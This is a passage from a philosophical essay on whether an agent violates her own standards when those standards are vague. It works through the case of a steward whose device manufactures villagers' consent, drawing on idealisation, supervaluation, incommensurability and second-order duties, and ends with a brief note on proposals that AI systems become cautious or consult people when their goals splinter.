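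Even a real boundary might not help the steward choose. Williams considers a rule that gives an outcome a value of 1 if it has some feature and 0 otherwise. Suppose the feature is the villagers' consent, and the steward is half-confident that their manufactured yes to the dam counts. She could instead build a flood wall, which they freely accept and which is worth 0.8. If her uncertainty is like uncertainty about a fact, the dam has an expected value of 0.5 and she should build the wall. If it is uncertainty about what matters, Williams thinks it should not enter the calculation. The dam is then worth either 1 or 0, and she cannot tell whether it is worth more than the wall. If epistemicism is true, he leans towards treating vagueness in a moral code as uncertainty about fact, but he knows of no compelling argument either way.

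### The same facts in a different order

The idealised steward could turn out differently depending on how she became ideal. She might, for example, be given two documents she has never read. One is a register of everyone who has drowned in the valley's floods since her grandmother's time. The other is the notebook of a villager who opposed the dam for thirty years because it would submerge the orchard her mother planted. The villager wrote the last entry the morning after the steward used the device, and in it she cannot think why she minded the dam.

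Suppose the steward reads the register first. The names shake her, and she asks what her rule about consent was for. She decides that it protected people from a ruler's mistakes about their welfare, so she resolves the conflict between her two standards by concluding that it is enough if people are safe and sincerely content. Then she reads the notebook. She finds it sad, but she reads the last entry as the end of a long distress, and she approves of the dam.

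Suppose she starts with the notebook, and the last entry horrifies her. She decides that she used to ask because people's wishes were theirs to change, so she resolves the conflict by ruling out any answer she has manufactured. Then she reads the register. She grieves over it and considers warning bells, houses on higher ground and another attempt at persuasion, but she condemns the dam.

Both stewards end up with the same facts and a consistent set of standards, and each can explain where the other went wrong. Let V stand for the steward's original standards, and u(V, x) for the standards she has after learning x and restoring consistency. With *r* for the register and *n* for the notebook, the order makes no difference only if

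u(u(V, *r*), *n*) = u(u(V, *n*), *r*)

In the standard theory of belief, someone who becomes certain of two facts and revises her probabilities by the usual rule reaches the same probabilities whichever fact she learns first. No such result holds for values in general. When the steward revises her standards after reading one document, she changes the standards she will use to interpret the other, so the order in which she reads them may affect which standards she ends up with.

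A defender could give her both documents at once and let her revise only afterwards. That removes this difference, but she still has to resolve the conflict between her standards, and she may resolve it differently depending on which half strikes her first. A better reply is that she could reread both documents many times, until the first impression wears off. The story shows that the result could depend on the path, but it is not evidence that any real person would remain so divided after enough rereading.

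### Whether the ideal self can speak for the actual one

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. He is criticizing the idea that a person's good is what she would want with full information, but the difficulty also applies to standards. To compare different lives properly, an adviser must know what each is like from the inside. If she lives them one after another and remembers the earlier ones, she misses what a later life is like for somebody who has known nothing else. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she has a collection of conflicting impressions and no obvious way to weigh them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's broader objection that the limitations that full information removes help shape our capacity to value.

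The steward's adviser faces an especially awkward case of this. Not minding the change is part of what villagers experience after the device has changed them, so she could fully know what their lives are like only by undergoing the change herself. If she then approved of the device, her approval, like theirs, would be a product of the device.

Connie Rosati raised a related doubt in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), which starts with choices that would make us different people, such as the choice between a secular life and a religious one. Norlin (1995), in a review, distinguishes two objections in the paper. First, the adviser may have no authority, because understanding every option takes empathy, and an agent who lacks empathy may be unmoved by what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Second, the adviser may be incoherent, because someone who could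 fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn insensitivity would have to keep changing, and would have no settled personality from which to prefer either.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also points out that the arguments apply only to *full* information. If the adviser knows all that the actual person is capable of knowing, most of the difficulty disappears. This seems right, and it fits the steward, who can read a register and a notebook and remain the same person. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers another of Rosati's objections, that full-information accounts identify a person with her present motivations and so cannot deal with her ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that those ideals are among her motivations, so the account can include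 them. But if the steward's ideals do not settle the question about the device either, including them leaves it open.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, in the service of something it can only describe as a bit like happiness, and it says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether it has seen something precious that he has missed or has lost touch with everything he cares about, and he doubts that anything settles which is true. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* makes a more realistic comparison between a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief and a computer scientist who is curious about the fate of patterns in a mathematical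 game. If enough learning turned the hunter-gatherer into the scientist, it is hard to see why the scientist's wishes should decide what the hunter-gatherer had valued all along.

The steward's values developed from familiar cases and became unreliable when she met an unfamiliar one. Full information would put her in a situation much less familiar than the one the device created.

Carlsmith also asks how anyone could identify the right procedure. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad arguments, but reliably turns altruistic readers into egoists. One has to decide whether reading it counts as learning or as a kind of brainwashing. Full information alone does not decide this, because it does not rank conflicting values. The agent's present attitudes may not decide it either, since she can be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else. Appealing to the attitudes of her idealised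 self makes the test circular and far too easy to pass, since a thoroughly brainwashed person will usually endorse the process that brainwashed him.

This objection is strongest in the steward's case. To idealise her, one must separate the influences that improve her judgement from those that merely give her a new one. But her standards left unsettled exactly this question of whether an answer produced by changing someone still counts as that person's answer. If she could already draw the line for herself, she could probably draw it for the villagers too.

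A further difficulty is explaining why anyone should idealise at all. David Enoch points out that we keep a watch in good order because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would not have that reason to change the battery. Likewise, if the steward's attitudes make something one of her standards, it is unclear why we should consult improved attitudes instead of the ones she has. Lonnie's case does not raise this difficulty, because he wants to feel better and is wrong about how. Nor does the father's, because he wants to respect his daughter's privacy and is failing to do so. But the steward may know perfectly well what the device does.

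### Settling for what every path agrees on

One reply is to idealise less. Yudkowsky warned against extrapolating a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering for others' good. The deputy could stay within that limit by handing the steward the notebook and asking whether she still thinks they consented. If she reads it and immediately says they didn't, it is reasonable to think her standards had excluded the device all along. But if she needs a year of argument and comes away with new concerns, it is more natural to say her standards have changed.

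Another reply is that the paths may converge if one follows them far enough, but nobody has shown that they must. If the hidden answer exists only where they converge, then whether claim (2) is true of the steward depends on the outcome of reflections that nobody can complete. Carlsmith allows for convergence but doubts that idealising subjectivists, as he calls people who define value in this way, can rely on it. In his view, a person has to create herself by choosing and cannot simply approximate the self she would become. Hart similarly thought that deciding a new case makes the aim more definite than it was. If they are right about the dam, the steward's later condemnation of it is partly a decision, and she cannot have violated that decision before she made it.

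The most secure reply is to stop demanding a complete answer and keep the verdicts on which all the paths agree. Carlsmith thinks that almost none of his plausible idealised selves would want to devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, however much they differed about stranger things. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky described a similar plan for humanity, which was to take all the states that people might reach once their principles and particular judgements had stopped conflicting, and look for what had the most coherent support among them. In 2004 he had suggested requiring less agreement to veto something than to bring it about, though in the same essay he came to doubt that this rule belonged in the starting design.

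The two idealised stewards disagree about the dam, but both would condemn using the device to make a village want to hand over its harvest for the steward's parties, because neither thinks that is what consent was for. If every acceptable path of reflection leads to that verdict, the steward would violate her own standards by using the device this way, even though she has never considered the case. A defender of this view still has to say which paths are acceptable, because a path that includes a session with the device could lead to any verdict. But it is easier to exclude that path than to choose a single best one.

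This reply concedes claim (2) for the dam itself, and the deputy's accusation fails unless the paths also agree about the dam. The steward has several deputies who learned the same standards from the same cases, and they could provide some evidence. Half of them could read the flood register first and half the notebook, and all of them could then reread both for as long as they liked before giving an opinion. If nearly all condemned the dam, that would be some reason to think their shared standards excluded it, though they might also share a prejudice. If they divided according to which document they had read first, it would be hard to maintain that their standards had contained the answer from the start.

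## The view that unsettled values still rule some acts out

The third answer to the puzzle qualifies claim (2) by holding that standards may rule out one of the available acts even when they do not settle which act is right. Deputies who disagreed about the dam would still condemn a steward who used the device to fill her own barns, whichever document they had read first. This answer relies on similar agreement, but among the possible meanings of the steward's standards as they stand, so nobody has to guess what she would think after years of reflection.

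### Collecting the readings

The method comes from the study of vague words, where philosophers call it supervaluation. Suppose a drummer has promised his neighbours not to practise in the evening. One could make "evening" precise by starting it at five, at six or at half past six, and ordinary usage doesn't make any one of these correct. But no competent speaker would start it at noon. If the drummer plays at nine, he breaks his promise on every acceptable starting time. If he plays at a quarter to six, he breaks it on some acceptable starting times and keeps it on others.

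A reading, which Williams (2014) calls a sharpening in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, is an acceptable way of making a term precise. He excludes any that gets a clear case wrong or treats cases inconsistently, for example by counting one patch of colour as red but not a redder one. A claim is determinately true if it is true on every remaining reading, determinately false if false on all of them, and indeterminate if they differ. Ordinary logic still holds, since on every reading a quarter to six either is evening or is not, though the readings differ about which.

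The same test applies to a person's standards. An act is determinately wrong by her standards if it is wrong on every reading of them that fits what she was already committed to. If it is wrong on only some of those readings, it is indeterminate whether the act is a violation.

At least three readings of "consent" fit the steward's twenty years of asking before she built:

- a sincere yes is consent, however it was caused;
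- a sincere yes is consent only if the asker did not cause it, leaving aside ordinary persuasion;
- a yes that follows a change in someone's wishes is consent only if the person approved the change beforehand.

Suppose she can do four things with the device. Each reading, combined with her aim of leaving people better off, gives each act a score. The scores are invented, and only comparisons within a column matter.

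| | However caused | Only if the asker did not cause it | Only if approved beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshape everyone for their own good | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Reshape volunteers only | 8 | −2 | 8 |
| Destroy the device | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reshape everyone to serve her | 2 | −12 | −12 |

Reshaping everyone for their own good does the most good if the agreement it produces counts as consent, but overrides everyone in the province if it doesn't. Reshaping volunteers satisfies the third reading because they have approved the change, but it does slightly badly on the second because the steward still causes what they later agree to. Destroying the device gives up its benefits but puts nobody's consent in doubt.

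Each of the first three acts is best on one reading of her standards, so they do not settle which of the three she should choose. But reshaping everyone to serve her comes last on all three readings, so she would still violate her standards by doing it.

This result depends on both of her standards. On the first reading, the villagers consent to serve her, and the act scores badly only because she could have done more for them. If she cared only about consent, the act would be acceptable on at least one reading.

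The dam is a harder case for the deputy because the first reading allows it, so his accusation remains indeterminate. He might have a stronger case against how she went about it. Suppose she never told the villagers what she had done, and many of them were frightened because they could not explain their own change of mind. Once changed, they would not have minded the truth, and it would have ended their fear. Telling them would therefore have left them better off and been the better act on all three readings. In that case her secrecy was a violation, even if it is unsettled whether using the device was.

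### What she may choose

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams proposes that an agent who is deciding what to do may make any choice that is not determinately impermissible. By this rule the steward may reshape everyone for their own good, reshape the volunteers or destroy the device.

Williams's reason, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, is that anyone who condemns her for reshaping the volunteers must assume that some reading other than the third is correct, and that assumption has no more support than hers. An observer who takes no side on the unsettled question has no grounds for complaint. Williams compares such acts to ones the law leaves unpunished, whether or not they remain illegal. He calls this status weak permission. He uses the term more loosely than von Wright did, because an act can be weakly permitted even if a rule forbids it on some readings.

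His simplest illustration is a bower bird that values only the number of blue objects in the world. It can peck right, which creates one blue object, peck left, which creates two objects on the borderline of blue, or do nothing. Pecking left is best if the borderline shade is blue, and pecking right is best if it isn't, so it is indeterminate which way the bird should peck. But pecking right is better than doing nothing whether or not the shade is blue, so the bird's value rules out doing nothing.

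Another bower bird case poses a problem for the rule. You have promised to bring the bird something blue, and you have only a blue plastic spoon and a plastic fork somewhere between green and blue. Bringing the fork does not determinately break your promise, so the rule allows it, but surely you should bring the spoon. Williams replies that bringing the fork need not be a worse act, but that choosing it shows a fault in you, because you had a reliable way to keep your word and used an unreliable one. In the paper on angst he goes further and reserves weakly permitted acts for occasions when no determinately permissible act is available.

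Whether the steward has a safe choice depends on how much her standards demand. If they only forbid her to act without consent, she can destroy the device without breaking them on any reading. If they also require her to do as much good as she can, destroying it is wrong on two of the three readings, and she has no safe choice. A steward who wants to use the device therefore has a motive to describe her wish to help people as a strict duty.

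Another approach counts the readings on which an act is permissible. Williams thinks the most promising theory that revises ordinary logic lets truth come in degrees and tells the agent to choose the act that it is most true to call permissible. If a claim's degree of truth is the proportion of readings on which it is true, then reshaping everyone lacks consent on two of the three readings, reshaping volunteers lacks it on one, and destroying the device lacks it on none. This gives the right advice about the spoon. But splitting the first reading in two, according to whether the villagers remember being changed, would shift the proportions without any change in the steward's values.

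### An accusation that names no alternative

The rule also forbids some acts that look innocent. Suppose the steward cannot decide between reshaping the volunteers and destroying the device, so she tosses a coin. The toss scores 6.5, 1.5 and 6.5 on average under the three readings, while the best act under each scores 10, 5 and 8. The toss is therefore wrong on every reading, even though she could have chosen either outcome directly. Williams accepts a result of this kind. He distinguishes choosing at random, which is still a way of making up one's mind, from letting a coin decide, which is an attempt to stay neutral. He admits that this bias towards deciding for oneself is puzzling.

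It is hard to believe that she betrays her values by tossing the coin. On each reading, some option ranks above the toss, but no single option does so on every reading. If she asks her accuser what she should have done, he cannot answer without taking a side on what consent is. But if she reshapes everyone to serve her, he can answer at once that she should at least have destroyed the device.

That suggests a narrower test. An act is a violation if every reading contains a rule that forbids it outright, or if some single act she could have done instead is better on every reading. Under this test, the fourth act in the table is still a violation, but the coin flip is not.

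### Making up one's mind

Williams had argued that indeterminacy by itself requires no particular belief, but he thinks that having to act makes a difference. The voter who may or may not have promised to support Mary has to vote for someone. If he votes for Mary because he promised, he also resolves to treat words like his as promises later, and he comes to believe that they were a promise this time.

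If the steward reshapes the volunteers because they approved beforehand, she similarly commits herself to the third reading. This rules out reshaping a village next year on the ground that everyone there is content afterwards, if the village never approved. Although each act is best on some reading, no single reading makes both best.

She may still feel uneasy about the volunteers, and Williams thinks that would be appropriate. She now believes she acted rightly, but she knows that the same deliberation could as easily have led her to destroy the device, which she now thinks would have been wrong. A colleague who faced the same choice with the same evidence and decided the other way would think she was mistaken. So she has reason to distrust how she reached her judgement, and will be tempted to keep reopening the question. By contrast, someone who can rescue only one of two cats from a burning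 house may grieve for the other, but does not have to wonder whether she rescued the wrong one.

An unreliable process can have a good result, so the unease is not evidence that the agent broke her standards. This offers another explanation of the reaction behind claim (3). People who feel that the steward let herself down by building the dam may be responding to how arbitrarily she decided a serious matter.

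### Values with no rate of exchange

Readings can also differ over how much one value counts against another. Williams gives numbers to the driver's choice between two charities. Suppose the gift produces either 20 units of artistic good or 25 units of relief from suffering, and that art gets a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and relief gets the rest. At art's lowest weight, art scores 8 and relief scores 15. At its highest, art scores 12 and relief scores 10. Adding a point to art's score makes these 9 against 15 and 13 against 10, so the driver is as torn as before.

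He takes the approach from Broome (1997), *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, which compares an adventurous career with a secure one. If the secure career pays enormously well, it is better, and if it pays a pittance, it is worse. For a range of salaries in between, there seems to be no answer. One might hold that within this range it is *false* that either career is better, or that it is *neither true nor false* that the secure one is better, which would make the comparison vague.

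Broome argues that if neither career is better within the range, the range must have sharp edges. Suppose a salary lies on a blurred upper edge. It is then false that the adventurous career is better at that salary, but not false that the secure one is. Broome's "collapsing principle" states that if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. The secure career is therefore better at that salary, so the salary was not on a blurred edge. But a sharp edge would mean that one more penny a year could turn an incomparable career into a better one, which is implausible. *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle*, a 2015 paper on the dispute, summarises this as the claim that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability.

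To support the principle, Broome imagines having to name a suburb of Canberra after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. Suppose there are two candidates, Exe and Wye. It is false that Wye is the greater, but it is not false that Exe is. The suburb should then obviously go to Exe, and Broome thinks this could not be obvious unless Exe were greater. But the spoon was also the obvious choice, and nobody infers from this that the fork was not blue. Elson (2014), in *Borderline cases and the collapsing principle*, argues that the principle yields a contradiction if anything is a borderline case and makes no difference if nothing is. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, builds a model in which values can be both incommensurable and vague.

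The failure of this argument does not refute the view that incommensurable values are vague. Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, defends the view against Joseph Raz's position that all three ordinary comparisons are simply false. Elson (2017), in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, argues that vagueness explains most of what is puzzling about choices between such values without relying on the collapsing principle.

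Ruth Chang's alternative starts from small improvements like the one that leaves the driver torn. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) applies the test to Sartre's student, who must either join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother. He would be just as torn if he learned that he could contribute slightly more to the fight. The options are therefore not equal, because that improvement would have broken a tie. Chang holds that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

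The small improvement shows that the options are not equal, but it does not show that they are on a par, because a range of readings predicts the same behaviour, as the driver's numbers illustrate. In a further argument, Chang imagines Jack, who has to sort people into bald and not bald and comes to Herbert, a borderline case. Jack can put him in either pile and stop thinking about it, but people who have made a hard choice keep wondering whether they were right. Williams answers that it doesn't matter which pile Herbert goes in. When somebody's labour or safety depends on a borderline case, people do keep wondering. This seems right, and it makes the two accounts hard to tell apart by how choosers feel.

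The parity and vagueness accounts differ less in the steward's case than they seem to, because on both she does wrong by her own standards if she chooses an act when a determinately better one was available. If two of her options are on a par, neither is better, and she violates nothing by choosing either. If the comparison is vague, it is indeterminate whether she chose the worse one.

### Allowed steps that end in a violation

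A person can do worse on every reading without ever taking a step that every reading condemns. Suppose the steward plans to use the device on one village and to pay a doctor to look after the people it changes. Call this X+. She could instead use it without the doctor (X), or leave the village alone (Y). To keep things simple, suppose there are only two readings, and write the score on the first before the score on the second:

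- X+ scores (6, 2);
- X scores (5, 1);
- Y scores (2, 6).

In spring she drops the plan and leaves the village alone. She has traded X+ for Y, which is better on the second reading, so the choice is allowed. The doctor, with nothing to do, leaves the province. In autumn she changes her mind and uses the device without him. She has traded Y for X, which is better on the first reading, so that is allowed too. But she has ended up with (5, 1) when she could have had (6, 2).

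Chang described a sequence like this in 2005. In Williams's version, Alpha is about to enter a machine that will alter him so much that it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out will be him. He cares only about himself. A broker offers to pay that person thousands if Alpha hands over a hundred dollars now, and Alpha may accept. The broker then offers to cancel the deal and return half the money, and Alpha may accept that too. If he accepts both offers, he loses fifty dollars whether or not he survives.

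Economists who study choice under uncertainty distinguish two kinds of preferences that help explain what goes wrong. With Bewley preferences, one option is at least as good as another only if every admissible view of the odds supports that ranking. With justifiable preferences, one supporting view is enough. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, a 2025 paper, notes that each kind satisfies at least one of two standard axioms. Bewley preferences are transitive, so if *a* is at least as good as *b*, and *b* as *c*, then *a* is at least as good as *c*, but they leave some pairs unranked. Justifiable preferences rank every pair but can break transitivity. The steward's permissions follow the second pattern, since Y is acceptable in place of X+, and X in place of Y, but X is not acceptable in place of X+.

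One could say that she violates her values over the year as a whole, but not in spring or in autumn. Williams compares this to rules about dating, which may allow someone to go out with either of two people but not with both at once. He finds this awkward when the choices come one after the other, because in autumn the same act is allowed on its own but forbidden as the second half of a series.

Binding resolutions remove the awkwardness. Williams imagines a scoreboard that lists every reading at the start. Each time the agent acts, she strikes off the readings on which the act was wrong. The steward strikes off the first reading when she leaves the village alone in spring. Only the second reading remains in autumn. On that reading X scores 1 and Y scores 6, so she may not use the device.

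The philosopher Adam Elga objects that rules of this sort change a person's state of mind when she has learned nothing relevant. Williams gives two replies. The scoreboard might be only a record that keeps her actions consistent without changing her opinions. Or she might make up her mind by taking her own conduct as evidence. She assumes that she acts rationally, observes that she used the device, and concludes that using it was rational. That reasoning may be harmless for Alpha, but it would be a dangerous habit in a ruler, who could conclude that her people had consented because she went ahead.

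Elga also found a case in which the theory wrongly rules out waiting. Suppose the steward will gain a benefit worth one point on each reading if she waits a month before choosing between X+ and Y. She expects to choose at random then, so waiting is worth (5, 5). Choosing X+ now is worth 6 on the first reading, and choosing Y now is worth 6 on the second. Waiting is therefore worse than some immediate choice on every reading, although she would keep both options and gain a point. Williams prefers to solve this by evaluating waiting on each reading as if she will later choose the option that is best on that reading, which makes waiting worth 7 on both. The narrower test does not need this assumption, because no single immediate act beats (5, 5) on both readings.

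The problem is worse when the first choice was a bad one. Suppose the device works only on a whole valley at once, and the steward uses it on the people of one valley for their own good. Under the scoreboard, her choice eliminates the second and third readings in the original table. When she reaches the next valley, only the first reading remains, and it ranks using the device above destroying it. If she then realized her mistake and destroyed the device, she would violate her standards, because binding would require her to repeat an act that they had originally just not ruled out.

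The narrower test avoids this as well. Summed over two valleys, the scores are (15, −5, −5) for using the device once and then destroying it, (20, −20, −20) for using it in both, and (10, 10, 10) for never using it. Neither alternative is better than using it once on every reading, so the steward may stop. The trade from X+ through Y to X remains a violation, since keeping to the original plan was better on both readings. But the awkwardness about autumn returns, and the steward can avoid the violation only by remembering what she did in spring.

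She would have a better defence if something in the summer had changed her standards, because no single set of readings would then cover both choices. Wang describes resolving a hard choice as this kind of change, in which a person deliberates and moves from having no preference to having one, rather than picking at random. He doubts that AI agents built to optimise fixed objectives can do this, since they would have to modify their own objectives, and he thinks that giving them the autonomy to do so involves trade-offs that nobody yet understands well. If he is right about resolution, someone who later breaks a resolution violates a standard she has added, and her original standards may never have settled the matter.

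Recent work in decision theory supports using many readings but also shows a limit to this approach. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) notes that Robert Aumann doubted whether even an ideally rational agent must be able to rank every pair of options. It represents an agent who cannot do so with a family of utility functions, which play the same formal role as the steward's readings. But *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports choice data in which incomplete preferences and failures of transitivity appear together, whereas established theories relax only one of the two requirements, completeness or transitivity. If every reading ranks *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*, then every reading ranks *a* above *c*. So no set of consistent readings can represent a person whose firm preferences run in a circle, and this method of finding violations cannot be applied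 to such a person.

### Whether the list of readings is settled

The case against the steward who reshapes everyone to serve her depends on the list having only those three readings. Her lawyer might propose a fourth: that people who accept a ruler consent to whatever makes them better subjects, and that the province does well when its ruler does. The act would score highly on that reading. The lawyer even has some evidence for it, since the steward once let villagers give up two days of harvest to mend her roof.

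This reading may be a borderline case of fitting her commitments. If so, it is indeterminate whether the act is determinately wrong. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and Williams mentions it as one way indeterminacy can return after a theory seems to have contained it.

How many acts this view rules out depends on which readings of the values it excludes. A method that rejected only acts that do worse on every objective would reject very few. Wang points out that it could not even rank preventing the Holocaust above having a piece of cake. Williams gets stronger verdicts about the charities by excluding extreme weights, but which weights count as extreme is also vague.

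One response is to admit doubtful readings of the values along with the clear ones. Fewer acts will then count as violations, but we can be more confident about those that do. It will sometimes be unclear whether a reading is doubtful enough to admit or simply wrong, so there is no final line between the readings. Some acts can still be clear violations without one, just as people can know that nine o'clock is evening without knowing exactly when evening begins.

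The deputies can also test a proposed reading on old cases. For twenty years, the steward went home when a village refused her. If serving her had been part of what she meant by people's good, she could have treated those villages as mistaken. Her record therefore seems to rule out the lawyer's reading. But a cleverer lawyer would propose a reading that fits every old case and departs from her record only where the device is involved. No old case can rule that out, so the deputies would have to argue that it is not a sensible continuation of what she was doing. They should not leave the argument to the steward, since people in experiments tend to settle on whichever interpretation benefits them. It would be better if the deputies drew up the list themselves, before anyone told them what she had done with the device.

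## The view that other duties apply when the values give no verdict

Even if the deputies can't rule out the lawyer's reading, under which villagers consent to whatever makes them better subjects, they can still object to how the steward came to adopt it. If she first thought of consent that way in the week she wanted more grain, she chose the reading to get the grain, and they can object to that without deciding what consent is.

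Defenders of the fourth answer to the puzzle hold that a person's standards include second-order duties, which are duties about how to choose when her other standards give no verdict. Suppose a football referee sees a collision that the rules of the game do not settle as either a foul or a fair challenge. He breaks no rule of the game by giving a penalty or by refusing one. But he breaks the standards of refereeing if he gives it because he has money on the match, and just as badly if he refuses it for that reason.

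Claim (1) then needs a qualification. An act is wrong by an agent's own standards only if those standards prohibit either the act or the way she chose it. Two stewards could use the device on the same village and build the same dam, yet only one of them might commit a violation.

### Aristotle and the Swiss judge

Aristotle gives an early version of this idea in his account of equity in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argues that laws are general, but some matters cannot be put in terms that are both general and correct. Lawmakers therefore settle for what is usually right, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle attributes this error to the nature of practical life, not to the law or the lawmakers. When a case arises that the general statement does not cover, a judge should say what the lawmaker would have said had he been there. Aristotle compares the judge's decision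 to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

The steward made her own rule, so she would have to ask what she would have said about the device if someone had described it to her twenty years ago. There may be no answer, for the same reasons that her idealised self may have none. But Aristotle also says that an equitable person tends to take less than his share even when the law is on his side. A steward with that habit would not insist on a doubtful reading of the rule that favoured her, whatever her younger self would have said.

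Under Article 1 of the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Swiss Civil Code* (1907), a court that finds no provision in the code has a duty to follow customary law or, if there is none, the rule that it would itself make as legislator. Aristotle's judge instead asks what the original lawmaker would have said. According to von Overbeck's *Some Observations on the Role of the Judge* (1977), nobody is certain how far Aristotle influenced Eugen Huber, the code's main author.

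Swiss judges have less freedom than this suggests. Von Overbeck explains that they should look first for an existing rule about a comparable situation. If they find none, they have to weigh all the interests involved and make a rule that fits the rest of the law and will suit later cases. In 1964, the Federal Court heard a case about building work that had made a tea-room and bakery hard to reach for two years. Under the code, an excessive nuisance had to stop and any other nuisance could continue. This one was clearly excessive, but stopping it would have meant abandoning the project. The court found a gap in the code and ruled that the builder could carry on but had to pay damages. A judge who decided the case by which party he liked better would have failed in his duty under Article 1, even though no provision of the code settled the dispute.

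Judges can also fill a gap without admitting it. According to von Overbeck, the legal scholar Arthur Meier-Hayoz complained that Swiss judges dislike acting as legislators and prefer to present new rules as interpretations of old ones. Meier-Hayoz thought that the court in a 1968 case about an Italian husband and his French-Italian wife had changed its policy to make divorce easier while claiming to read the statute more strictly. The steward would do something similar if she told her deputies that the device was only a new kind of persuasion, so her old practice already covered it.

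### How Sartre's student could choose badly

In a lecture defending existentialism, Sartre (1946) describes a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, and who had no rule for what to do when his values did not settle the matter. A Christian should love his neighbour, but that does not settle whether the student owes more to his mother or to his fellow fighters. Kant's followers should never treat people merely as means, but the student risks treating the fighters that way if he stays and his mother that way if he leaves. He cannot decide by how much he loves her, because only staying would prove that he loves her enough to stay. He cannot leave the decision to a priest either, because some priests were in the resistance and others collaborated, so in choosing a priest he would already be choosing the advice.

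Sartre told the student that he was free and had to choose. He thought that neither choice would be irresponsible, but that some ways of choosing were unacceptable. In his view, people who say that passion drove them, or that they never had a choice, are deceiving themselves about their freedom. He at first calls this an error and declines to judge it morally, but soon afterwards he calls those who hide behind such excuses cowards. On this account the student could choose badly whether he left or stayed, for example by picking a priest who was bound to send him to England and then saying that the Church had sent him.

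Sartre also makes the much stronger claim that anyone who realises that values depend on human choice must want freedom for other people as well as for himself. If that is right, the steward may not take away a village's power to refuse her, however honestly she reaches the decision. Sartre's reason is that each person's freedom depends on everyone else's. But a ruler with the device depends on other people's freedom much less than most of us do, and it is unclear why she could not want freedom only for herself. Second-order duties require only the weaker claim that people can be at fault for deceiving themselves about a choice.

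The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* treats the student's case as a conflict, in which several precepts apply and demand different things. No rule applied to the flatmates' hamper, though someone could deceive himself in either situation. Middelkoop discusses a criticism of Sartre by the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thought the conflict showed that the student could not be inventing his values. If he were inventing them, he could end the dilemma by declaring that his mother had no claim on him. Defenders of second-order duties should agree with Taylor, because a person who could invent all his standards at the moment of choosing could also invent one that excused the way he chose.

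### Five duties and the steward

Several duties could apply when a person's other standards give no verdict.

| Duty | What would breach it |
|---|---|
| Notice that the case is new | Treating it as familiar without checking |
| Do not choose a reading for your own benefit | Adopting a reading because of what you gain from it |
| Consult those affected | Not asking them, or asking only when they can no longer object |
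| Prefer acts that can be reversed | Doing something permanent when a reversible act would serve nearly as well |
| Keep to a reading once chosen | Dropping it when it becomes inconvenient |

Suppose the steward first used the device after a village had refused her dam for the third time. The dam would power a mill she owned. She told her clerk that the device was a better way of explaining things, and thought no more about it. She did not mention it to anyone in the valley because she expected them to object.

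She clearly failed to notice that the case was new. The mill is suspicious, but it does not prove that she chose her reading for her own benefit, since she might have built the dam because of the floods alone. We can test this by imagining that someone else gains. Suppose a rival steals the device and makes the whole province want a new ruler. If a sincere yes is consent however it was caused, the province has consented to replace her. If she calls this a fraud, she is dropping her reading as soon as it becomes inconvenient, which suggests that she adopted it for her own benefit. She could honestly change her mind, but then she would have to admit that the same doubt applies to her dam.

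She also failed to ask the villagers, "May I change what you want?" She should have asked before she used the device, when she would not have manufactured their answer. If they had refused, she could have gone ahead only by claiming that their later agreement cancelled the refusal. Asking would have made the case much more like the ones she knew, which may be why she didn't.

It is less clear whether she could have reversed her act. She could demolish the dam, although that would not bring back the orchard. She could perhaps use the device to restore the villagers' old wishes, but only they would be entitled to ask for that, and by then they would be content and would not want it.

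Another steward might call a meeting in every village before using the device. She tells people that she does not know whether the agreement it produces would count as consent, and she gives up the mill. The meetings are evenly divided. She tries a flood wall first, but the river breaks it and nine people drown. She then uses the device and builds the dam. Whether she had the villagers' consent is just as unsettled, but she has a good claim to have met her second-order duties.

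### Caution in artificial agents

Some AI researchers have proposed similar duties for the systems they design. Stuart Armstrong, who has given a formal account of value splintering, suggests that when a goal splinters, it is a good time for an AI to become conservative or ask people for guidance. He also distinguishes between preferences that people have not expressed in enough detail and those that are unsettled. Asking more questions can help with the first kind, but the second also requires some way to resolve the ambiguity. The steward's meetings could run into the same problem. The villagers learned the word "consent" in the same world as she did, so they may be no more able than she is to tell whether a manufactured yes counts. They can still tell her whether they want her to use the device on them.

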